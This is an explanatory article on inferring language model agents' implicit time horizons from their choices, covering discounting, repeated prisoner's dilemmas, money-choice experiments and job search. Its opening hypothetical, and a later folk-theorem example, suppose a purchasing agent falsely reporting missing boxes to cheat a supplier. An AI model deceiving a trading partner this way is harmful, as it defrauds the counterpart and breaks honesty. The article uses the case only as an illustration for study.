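# Measuring the implicit time horizon of language model agents in repeated interactions

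## Discounting, time horizons and repeated games

Suppose a language model agent buys parts for a workshop from the same supplier every week. One Monday the supplier ships before payment, so the agent could falsely report half the boxes missing and avoid paying for them. This would probably work once, but the supplier would then demand payment in advance or stop selling to the workshop, leaving it a little worse off every week afterward. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much those later losses count relative to Monday's gain.

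Economists have studied this trade-off in people and firms for decades. Researchers now study whether language model agents also act as if they discount the future, and how steeply. These agents are programs built around a language model that take actions over many steps, such as placing orders or haggling repeatedly with the same counterpart. An agent's implicit time horizon is how far ahead it weighs consequences, as inferred from its choices, regardless of what it says or what its instructions state. Because an agent's answer about its horizon may not match its behavior, the horizon has to be measured from its choices, using tools from the economics of choice over time and the theory of repeated games.

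### Discounting and the effective horizon

The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. An agent with a factor of 0.9 treats 100 points next week as worth 90 today. Under exponential discounting every further period shrinks the payoff by the same factor d, so an amount A at a delay of D periods has the present value

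value = A × d^D

and 100 points ten weeks away are worth about 35.

People often depart from this pattern. Their valuations tend to fall quickly over the first stretch of delay and slowly after that, and a hyperbola fits such choices better:

value = A / (1 + kD)

Here k sets how steeply value falls with delay. The difference matters because a hyperbolic discounter can change its mind just because time passes. If k = 0.5 per week, 100 points in two weeks are worth 100/2 = 50 points now, so an agent offered 60 points now takes the 60. If both options are ten weeks further away, they are worth 10 and about 14, so the agent prefers to wait for the 100. Ten weeks later, when the 60 points are available immediately, it will switch back. An exponential discounter never does this, because the extra ten weeks reduce the value of both options by the same proportion. A hyperbolic agent in the workshop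 could sincerely plan to deal honestly next month and still cheat when next month came.

Later weeks can also count for less because the supplier may close or the workshop may replace the agent before then. The continuation probability is the chance that another round follows the current one. Laboratory experiments set it directly by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues. With a continuation probability of 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, and only about 13 percent of games run past the seventh.

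Multiplying the agent's own discount factor by the continuation probability gives the effective discount factor, and from here on d stands for that product. An agent with a factor of its own of 0.98, in a game that continues with probability 0.97, has d of about 0.95. Counting the current round in full, the weights on all rounds add up to

1 + d + d² + d³ + … = 1 / (1 − d)

The effective horizon is the sum of the discount weights over all rounds, starting with the current one, which is 1/(1 − d) for a discount factor d. With d = 0.95 it is 20 rounds, so the agent values an endless stream of equal payoffs as much as 20 of those payoffs received immediately. Rounds after the twentieth still carry about 36 percent of the total weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off. It is very sensitive to d when d is close to 1, and raising d from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens it from 20 rounds to 100. The formula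 applies to exponential discounting. Hyperbolic weights over an endless series of rounds add up to infinity, so a hyperbolic discounter has a finite horizon only if the game may stop.

In theory, the multiplication makes a delayed payoff equivalent to one that may not come. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) tested whether people treat the two alike by holding d at 0.75 and varying its source. Subjects cooperated most when random stopping alone produced the 0.75. When the first four rounds were certain to be played but had shrinking payoffs, and random stopping began only afterwards, more subjects defected throughout, even though these games were longer on average. The difference was modest, but it means the product is a modelling convenience, and there is no obvious reason to expect language models to follow it more closely than people do.

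### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the workshop, cooperating means dealing honestly and defecting means cheating. The table gives the usual payoffs, with the agent's payoff first.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
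| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Yet both players score more when they both cooperate (3 each) than when they both defect (1 each). Mutual cooperation also beats taking turns at defecting, which would give each player an average of 2.5 a round.

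Repetition changes the sum. Suppose the supplier follows the strategy that game theorists call Grim: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. An agent that always cooperates with this partner collects 3 in every round, worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

An agent that defects now collects 5 once. From the next round on the supplier defects, and the agent's best reply is to defect as well, for 1 a round:

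5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d / (1 − d)

Cooperation is worthwhile when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) leaves 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to 4d ≥ 2, or d ≥ 0.5. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the general threshold:

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the agent's immediate gain from defecting. Delaying the defection does not change the result, because the agent would face the same comparison in every round. At d = 0.95, cooperation is worth 60 and defection 24, but at d = 0.3 defection is worth more, at about 5.4 compared with 4.3.

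*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) derives the same condition after rescaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. The extra gain from defecting against a cooperator is then g, and the threshold is g/(1 + g). Here g is 1, so the threshold is again 0.5. S does not appear in either version because the derivation assumes the agent is certain of its partner's strategy. An agent that is unsure must also consider S. The derivation also assumes that the game has no known last round, since backward induction from a known last round predicts defection from the start.

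Cooperation is harder to sustain with a partner more forgiving than Grim. Tit for tat opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's previous move. An agent can defect once, cooperate through one round of punishment, and return to mutual cooperation, earning 5 + 0 over those two rounds instead of 3 + 3. Steady cooperation is at least as good only if 3 + 3d ≥ 5, so the threshold for d rises to two thirds.

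A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an effective horizon of two rounds. If an agent cooperates with a Grim partner at these payoffs because it has weighed the future, its horizon is at least two rounds, but the choice does not show whether it is three rounds or three hundred. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to move the threshold by changing the payoffs. Fréchette and Yuksel did so for their own purposes. They lowered the reward for mutual cooperation from 40 to 24 and kept the other payoffs at 48, 20 and 12, which raised the threshold from 0.29 to 0.86 and the corresponding effective horizon from 1.4 rounds to seven.

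### What patience permits

Players patient enough to meet the threshold may cooperate, but theory does not imply that they will. The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Under this theorem, almost any pattern of average payoffs can be stable if players are patient enough, provided that the rules of the game can produce it and that each player gets more than it could secure alone. "Stable" means that neither player gains by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own.

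With the payoffs above, a player can always secure 1 a round by defecting. Permanent cooperation gives each player 3. Both players also average more than 1 if the agent cheats the supplier every third week and the supplier tolerates it because any protest would bring permanent mutual defection. The agent then averages about 3.7 and the supplier 2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at any level of patience, because cooperating with a partner who always defects only loses points. Patience therefore widens the range of stable outcomes, including some that are exploitative.

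Evidence from people fits this looser reading. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. By the seventh repeated game, subjects opened with cooperation 49 percent of the time where the game could support mutual cooperation in equilibrium, and 14 percent of the time where it could not. Expected later rounds clearly affect what players do now, an influence known as the shadow of the future. But defection is only weak evidence of a short horizon, because about half of the subjects still opened with it where cooperation was sustainable, and cooperation rates ranged from very low to very high across those games.

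### Four kinds of horizon

The word "horizon" covers several things in research on language models, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

An experimenter can tell an agent its horizon. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one set of trials, they told the models that the interaction would end after each round with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, which gives an expected length of 100, 10, 5 or 2 rounds. When the ending probability is 0.5, the continuation probability is also 0.5, which is exactly the Grim threshold for these payoffs, so even a perfectly patient agent would be indifferent between cooperating and cheating.

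The discount factor describes how much the agent values future rounds, which is separate from what it knows about them. A myopic agent may know that 100 rounds lie ahead and still give weight only to the current one. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a time horizon, the future moment at which someone will judge the outcome, from a temporal preference, the degree to which an agent values outcomes differently depending on when they occur. They also found that a stated horizon can have no effect on choices. They offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, together with a deadline. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model still picked the ten-year option about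 half the time, and its choice depended on the order in which the options were presented and hardly at all on the size of the reward. The model was not using the deadline, so these choices are not evidence of patience. Larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and several Claude models, chose the $20,000 in 95 to 100 percent of these cases, so the failure occurs mainly in weaker models.

An agent is also limited in how far ahead it can plan. Caring about round 20 does not help an agent that cannot work out how a lie in round 1 will affect round 20, or that has lost the record of round 1 by then. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists between sessions. They add that the software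 around a model often limits the length of the tasks the agent can finish. This also applies to repeated games, where an agent whose software discards old messages may treat a regular partner as a stranger each week. An observer who saw only the agent's moves would call it impatient.

Finally, "time horizon" in news about AI progress usually means the length of task that an agent can *complete*. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for how an AI agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an error range from under 2 hours to over 20. In May 2026 METR added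 a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

METR's task horizons measure difficulty in hours of human work, which the AI usually completes much faster. They don't measure how the agent weighs a gain now against a loss later. METR's tasks are self-contained, and as of January 2026 none of them involved repeated exchanges with a person, let alone a partner who could retaliate. A long repeated game would not count as a long task either. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand rounds of the prisoner's dilemma seem much the same. An agent with a task horizon of many hours could still play myopically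 in every round, and a much weaker model that cooperated out of habit would look more far-sighted than it is.

### From years to rounds

Tests of patience with money usually produce a discount rate per year, while the threshold of 0.5 applies to the discount factor per round, so comparing them requires specifying how long a round lasts. An agent that discounts at 10 percent a year has an annual discount factor of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With n rounds in a year, its factor per round is the nth root of 1/1.1. The table assumes exponential discounting and a game that is certain to continue.

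| Time between rounds | Discount factor per round | Effective horizon in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.909 | 11 |
| One week | 0.9982 | about 550 |
| One day | 0.99974 | about 3,800 |
| One second | just under 1 | about 330 million |

The same attitude to money can produce a horizon of 11 rounds or 330 million, depending on the length of a round. For impatience alone to push an agent's discount factor below 0.5 per round in a weekly trade, the agent would have to value a trillion dollars a year from now at a small fraction of a cent today. Nobody shows such preferences in choices about money. Yet people and language models do defect in repeated games with much shorter rounds, so ordinary impatience cannot explain those defections. The agent may instead expect the game to stop soon, distrust its partner, or fail to think ahead.

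A model may also treat a "round" as something other than a stretch of time. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt mentions rounds and points but no dates, so a model could take the next round to be a second away or a year away. Researchers therefore cannot apply an annual rate from a questionnaire about money directly to the threshold for cooperation. They have to estimate the discount factor per round from choices in the game itself, or use a prompt that states how much time passes between rounds.

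## Choices between money now and money later

Choices about money are the simplest test of discounting because they involve no partner to trust and no uncertainty about which round is the last. The model chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and the researcher varies the sums until the choice changes. Published results conflict. Most of the large models from 2025 give consistent answers that imply discounting of a few percent a year, while several small open models show no sensible trade-off between delay and reward. Differences in ability explain part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from whom the model is choosing for and which sums are offered.

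### From a list of choices to a rate

Take an agent that can have $100 today or a larger sum in a year. It takes the $100 when the later sum is $105 or less, and waits when the later sum is $106 or more. Its indifference point, the later sum that it values exactly as much as $100 now, must lie between $105 and $106. If interest compounds continuously, an agent with an annual rate r is indifferent between $100 now and X dollars in T years when

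X = 100 × e^(rT)

With T = 1, the two ends of the gap give rates of 4.9 and 5.8 percent. Smaller steps between the offers would narrow the range.

An indifference point also gives the k of a hyperbolic discounter. Rearranging the formula value = A / (1 + kD) gives

k = (A / value − 1) / D

where psychologists usually count D in days. An agent that is indifferent between $80 today and $100 in 100 days has k = (100/80 − 1)/100 = 0.0025. At that k, a reward 100 days away keeps 80 percent of its value. At k = 0.013 it keeps 1/(1 + 1.3), or 43 percent.

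A list of choices can only measure discount rates that fall within the range its offers cover. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight questions. The later option was always 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier option, paid in one week, fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the eighth. The model had to name the first question at which it would choose to wait. In the second question, waiting three more weeks turns 19 cents into 20, a return of about 89 percent a year. Every agent with a lower annual discount rate should therefore first choose to wait at that question, whether its rate is 4 percent or 80 percent.

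### Rates for models choosing on a user's behalf

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, used much finer steps. They tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025, so the strongest models of December 2026 are not among them. In their prompt the model is "making a choice for a user" between $100 right now and a larger sum later, and it has to explain its reasoning. The later sums were as follows:

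| Delay | Later sums | Step |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $100.10 to $105 | $0.10 |
| Six months | $100.50 to $115 | $0.50 |
| One year | $101 to $120 | $1 |
| Five years | $111 to $250 | $1 |

Each model answered every question 20 times, with the two options in reverse order half the time. That makes 4,800 answers per model.

An agent with one fixed rate would take the $100 whenever the later sum was below its indifference point and wait whenever it was above. On a graph of how often it waits at each sum, its choices form a single step from 0 to 100 percent. Real models produce more ragged curves. Fish and colleagues tried annual rates in increments of 0.1 percentage points and called the rate whose steps lay closest to the model's curves, averaged over the four delays, the litmus score. The reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between the curves and those steps, so a perfectly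 consistent agent scores 1 and one that flips a coin scores 0.5.

The competency score is the share of correct choices a model makes in a separate experiment. The prompt states the user's annual rate, from 1 to 20 percent, and the model chooses between $100 and sums just above or below the correct cut-off. A model that failed this test could not apply a stated rate, so its litmus score would mean little.

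| Model | Overall rate (litmus) | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
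| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
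| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | none | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has no competency score because Google had withdrawn it before that experiment. The other 15 models all scored at least 0.94, and newer models tended to be more reliable. GPT-5 came closest to exponential discounting, with discount rates between 4.7 and 5.4 percent at every delay.

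Nine of the 16 models have their highest discount rate at one month. Hyperbolic discounting would produce this, but so would a fixed cost of waiting. Suppose an agent discounts at 5 percent a year and also wants a flat $1 for the bother of being paid later. It would then require $101.42 to wait a month for $100, which looks like an annual rate of 17 percent. At five years the extra dollar adds little, and the rate looks like 5.2 percent. Fish and colleagues suggest a cost of this kind, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave an answer that supports them in one of 20 trials. It took $100 now over $105 in a month, partly because the user might forget to claim the money and $5 was too little to justify keeping track of it. Neither account fits the six Claude models, whose rates all rise between one year and five, because both accounts predict a fall.

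These rates may also be a poor measure of the models' own patience, because the model is choosing for somebody else. An adviser who knows nothing about a client would probably ask whether the client could do better by taking the $100 and investing it, and that comparison could produce rates of around 5 percent. Gemini's reasons were about the user's emergencies and memory. The competency results also support this reading, since the models switch to another rate as soon as the prompt supplies one. Choices about money are a poor measure of patience even when people choose for themselves. Someone who can borrow cheaply should accept any later sum that beats the interest on a loan, however impatient they are, and spend the borrowed money today.

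For some purposes, a model's advice is the right thing to measure. Fish and colleagues designed the test mainly for cases where people delegate decisions, and the workshop's purchasing agent also acts for someone else. But a low discount rate in this test is weak evidence that a model would be patient when choosing for itself. Repeating the questions without the words "for a user" would be an easy way to find out how much those words affect the answers.

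Fish and colleagues ran a narrower check on wording. They added one of 36 names for the user and repeated the test on six models. Differences between models explained 97.9 percent of the variation in rates, and the names had no significant effect overall, though Gemini 3 Pro Preview applied a slightly higher rate to women's names (13.0 percent) than to men's (12.3 percent). The result shows that a trivial change in wording has little effect on the rates, but every version still included a user.

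Taken at face value, the rates put all 16 models far above the two-round threshold for cooperation with a Grim partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With one round a week and no chance of the game ending, a rate of 11.4 percent a year gives an effective horizon of about 460 rounds, and 3.8 percent gives about 1,370. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates carry over to other settings, and they trust the ranking of models more than the numbers. Their repeated pricing game, which tests for collusion, is closer to the workshop's situation.

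### Whether models are more patient than people

Early models looked less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play survey participants who earned tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years after that, at annual interest rates from 5 to 200 percent. GPT-3.5 leaned towards the earlier payment regardless of the interest rate. At the longest delay, it was no more likely to wait for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but still discounted more steeply than people do. Reasoning step by step before answering made it more patient, though still less so than people. Both models date from the first half of 2023, and these results are now mainly of historical interest.

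Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the reverse with newer models. They used the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, which Kirby and colleagues developed for people. Each question has a value of k at which the two options are equally good. The researcher scores a set of answers by trying a range of k values and keeping the one that is consistent with the most answers.

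| Respondent | k per day | Value left after 100 days | Answers that fit k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini, Claude | 0.0016 | 86% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 80% | 89% |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 43% | 96% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 29% | 94% |

The Qwen models, small open models from Alibaba, answered as "a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances". On this measure the models discount five to eight times less steeply than the human controls.

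The same models look impatient, though, when their rates are compared with those in *EconEvals*. Losing 20 percent of a reward's value in 100 days amounts to about 81 percent a year, and k = 0.0016 to about 54 percent. No Claude or Gemini model in *EconEvals* had an overall rate above 11.4 percent. The questionnaire uses smaller sums, mostly tens of dollars, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. A model may copy that habit when playing an ordinary adult, but there is less reason for it to do so when choosing for a user.

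Human discount rates also vary between studies. Over 100 days, the controls' k of 0.013 is equivalent to roughly 300 percent a year, while the human studies that Goli and Singh used for comparison all found annual rates below 100 percent. A model that discounts at 81 percent a year is therefore very patient compared with the controls but fairly ordinary compared with the people in those studies. A claim that models are more or less patient than people means little without the name of the human study and the size of the sums.

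### Whether the choices are orderly

A low k on the questionnaire does not prove that a model weighs delay against reward, because a model that answered "later" to every question would get the lowest possible k and a perfect consistency score. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the two Qwen models. For each of the 27 questions, they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find where the model changed its answer.

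The patience largely disappeared. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 26 of the 27 questions, at sums that implied a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, about 7 and 30 times its questionnaire score. Qwen3-8B changed its answer in only eight questions, with a mean k of 0.084. When Qwen3-4B wrote its reasoning first, it often refused to wait, however large the later sum. It took $31 today over $620 in a week because the $31 gave "immediate access". The search assumes that a model has a single turning point for each question. If its answers flip back and forth, the search will stop at one of several flips, and the resulting k will be close to meaningless.

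Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found little order in small open models. They offered sums between $6 and $85, with the later payment up to 180 days away, and fitted the probability of waiting with the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

The premium is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the earlier one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For an agent that discounts, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay needs a larger premium to keep the probability of waiting the same. In Qwen3-4B, longer delays needed a *smaller* premium. Most of the other models, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, did not show the expected pattern either. Qwen3-8B clearly showed it, both with and without written reasoning.

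Some of this disorder may come from the offers. One of Tak and colleagues' two question sets has premiums of 17 to 43 percent for waits of two to six weeks. An agent with an annual discount rate below about 130 percent should always wait, so a patient model's answers to these questions don't show how it handles delay. The fit then depends on the other set, where delays seem to lengthen as premiums shrink, which makes the effects of delay and premium harder to separate. These features could blur the pattern for a patient model, but they do not explain why Qwen3-4B's pattern was reversed.

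Which of the two Qwen models looks more consistent also depends on the study. Qwen3-4B answers the questionnaire consistently and has a turning point for nearly every question in the search, but it fails the test by Tak and colleagues. Qwen3-8B passes that test but has few turning points in the search. Neither model looks consistent throughout, so a stable discount rate is probably the wrong description of models this small.

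The larger models in *EconEvals* do not show the reversed pattern. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's annual rate fell most sharply, from 24.8 percent at one month to 9.0 percent at five years. Even so, it required only about $102 to wait a month and about $157 to wait five years. All 16 models required a larger total for longer delays.

Deadlines allow a stricter test because they make one of the answers wrong. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models their investment problem, in which the choice is between $20,000 in six months and far more in ten years. Each model received 960 versions, which combined ten deadline settings (including no deadline), three later rewards ($100,000, $300,000 and $500,000), two orders, two label styles and eight ways of framing the task.

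With deadlines of one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The Claude models and the strongest of the others nearly always chose it, but the original Qwen3-4B did so in only 24 percent of cases. It chose the ten-year option 55 percent of the time with a one-year deadline, 82 percent with two years and 92 percent with five. Most of its choices were therefore for money that would arrive too late, though a researcher who looked only at the smooth rise in these percentages might mistake it for a well-graded sense of time.

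Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models reason about the deadline at all. The models almost never chose the later reward when the deadline was under ten years, and almost always did when it was exactly ten. A crude rule such as "under ten years, take the early money" could produce this jump, but so would correct reasoning, because the later reward arrives at ten years. The evidence for a shortcut is better for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose choices at deadlines of 20 and 50 years came to depend on which option the prompt listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 kept choosing the later reward, so its answers fit either explanation.

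The order of the options also affected some models' choices when there was no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year reward 94 percent of the time when it came second in the prompt and 17 percent when it came first. Its 55 percent average therefore reflects a tendency to pick the second option, not mild patience. GPT-5.4 was steadier, at 92 and 83 percent. It also responded to the size of the reward, waiting for $100,000 in 62.5 percent of cases and for $300,000 in all of them.

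In *EconEvals*, the order of the options was reversed in half the trials, so a model that chose by position would have had a reliability of about 0.5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the version before 4.6, scored 0.91, so it is very unlikely to have been choosing by position. Closely related models can therefore choose consistently in one money test and by position in another.

### How far the prompt moves the answer

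If a model has its own time preference, that preference should survive a change of role reasonably well. Mazyaki and colleagues measured how easily a prompt could shift it. They asked each model their eight questions twice, once with an instruction to be "future-oriented" and once with an instruction to be "present-oriented". They converted each switching point into a discount factor for the three-week wait and subtracted the present-oriented average from the future-oriented one. The largest possible difference was 0.33, from a factor of 0.95 down to 0.62.

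Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near it. GPT-4o moved the wrong way, discounting more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, and the smaller Llama 3.1 model's answers were scattered. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also leaned towards the earlier money when the prompt described a national disaster and towards the later money when they played a finance minister. No model's answers changed much between Iran, the United States and Europe.

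The format probably widened the gap between models. Each model had to reply with only a single number, which favours models that reason privately before they answer, such as DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini. An unchanging answer is not necessarily a fault. A model that applies an ordinary interest rate should switch at the second question in most of these roles. The list cannot register any annual rate below 89 percent, so an instruction to be more future-oriented could not change that model's answer. The difference measures how well a model follows an instruction about time, not which rate it would use without one.

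Roles can also have the opposite of the expected effect. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the two Qwen models answer the questionnaire as a heroin user in treatment, k rose by a factor of about 1.6 in both, not far from the doubling in real patients. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the same role led it to choose "later" in 22 of the 27 questions. It wrote about building better habits and staying focused on recovery. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had at once. It seems to have been playing a patient who was trying to get well rather than comparing the amounts and delays.

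Models sometimes describe their own answers as role-play. Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model why it had waited to switch until the seventh question, where the earlier payment was down to 14 cents. It first cited the size of the difference. When pressed, it replied that it had no personal preferences or use for money and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". Such explanations are weak evidence about what produced a choice, but this one fits the rest of the results. A question about money with no further context doesn't specify whose money it is, and the discount rate depends heavily on what the model assumes. Studies that infer patience from job search or bargaining at least give the model a definite position and something to lose by waiting.

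## Patience inferred from job search and bargaining

A worker who turns down a mediocre job gives up income now for the chance of a better wage later, and a seller who rejects a reasonable price gives up an immediate sale for the chance of better terms. Anyone who knows the payoffs and the odds can work out which discount factors would make the refusal worthwhile, without asking the worker or seller how patient they are.

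The two tasks have suggested opposite conclusions about language models' patience. In job search, small open models act as if a day's delay reduced a payment's value by 20 to 80 percent. In bargaining, newer models split the gains so evenly that they would look patient under the standard formula, even when prompted to discount steeply. Both results probably reflect habits, such as taking any above-average offer or splitting the difference, more than how the models discount future payoffs.

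### The reservation wage

In economist John McCall's 1970 model of job search, an unemployed worker receives one wage offer per period, which here is a day. A worker who accepts earns that wage every day from then on, while one who refuses collects unemployment benefit for the day and gets a new offer the next day. The best policy is to accept any wage above a cut-off, called the reservation wage, and refuse any below it. More patient workers have higher reservation wages.

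Suppose the benefit is 50 and each offer is either 100 or 200, with equal odds. Everybody should take 200, so the only open question is whether to take 100. Taking it is worth 100/(1 − d). Refusing it brings 50 today and an even chance of 200 a day from tomorrow. If the 200 does not come, the worker faces another offer of 100. For a worker who is exactly indifferent, that position is again worth 100/(1 − d), so

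100/(1 − d) = 50 + d × [½ × 200/(1 − d) + ½ × 100/(1 − d)]

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 100 = 50(1 − d) + 150d, so d = 0.5. A worker who refuses the 100 must have a discount factor above 0.5.

One refusal gives only a lower bound. With a wide range of offers, a researcher can find the reservation wage w itself and solve for d. If b is the benefit and G is the average amount by which tomorrow's offer will exceed w, counting lower offers as zero, then

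w − b = G × d/(1 − d), so d = (w − b) / (w − b + G)

In the example, w − b is 50 and G is half of 100, which gives 0.5 again. The d in these formulas is the effective discount factor. If the worker also had a 10 percent chance of dying each day, the worker would refuse the 100 only if their own discount factor were above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

### Job search by small open models

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to eight open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which was small even for 2025. The prompt stated the benefit, the average and spread of the offers, the daily chance of dying and the current offer, and the model answered yes or no. Cook and colleagues repeated the question over a schedule of offers, then did the same with different values for the other quantities.

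A switching point counted as a reservation wage only if it passed three tests. First, two acceptance rates, one below the switching point and one above it, had to fit the model's answers better than a single rate for all wages. Second, the rate above the point had to be higher than the rate below it. Third, the model had to accept fewer than half of the wages below the point and refuse fewer than half of those above it.

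Even a switching point that passes may not correspond to any discount factor. If it is below the unemployment benefit, the model is accepting a permanent wage lower than what it would receive while unemployed, which no degree of impatience can justify.

Many models recognised McCall's task, so Cook and colleagues also disguised it. In one version, the model owned a financial asset that paid a dividend and received offers to buy it. In another, the model was a seller with a reserve price in a trading market. The discount factors below come from their regression, for a case that is average except that the benefit is lower than the average offer.

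| Model | Reservation wages found | Discount factors found | Factor, asset version | Factor, job version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 1,080 | 874 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 1,030 | 736 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 1,044 | 626 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 1,029 | 700 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning (14B) | 758 | 324 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (14B) | 618 | 273 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
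| OLMo 2 (13B) | 226 | 186 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 134 | essentially none | – | – |

Average discount factors generally fell between 0.2 and 0.8, which means effective horizons of 1.25 to 5 days in the job version. The smallest model accepted almost every offer. The two Phi 4 models with extra reasoning training produced usable answers less often than plain Phi 4.

Changing the story changed the factors substantially. Compared with the asset version, the job version raised Mistral Small 3.1's factor by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. Cook and colleagues suggest that familiarity with McCall's model makes most of these models act more patiently, with Phi 4 and OLMo 2 as exceptions. They present this as one of several possible explanations, and the versions also differ in ways other than how recognisable they are.

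The discount factors also varied within a single model and a single story, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 in nearly every case. Numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29. However, the wording and the stated quantities explained 83 to 93 percent of the variation in the models' reservation wages, so the models were not choosing at random but following some rule other than a fixed discount factor.

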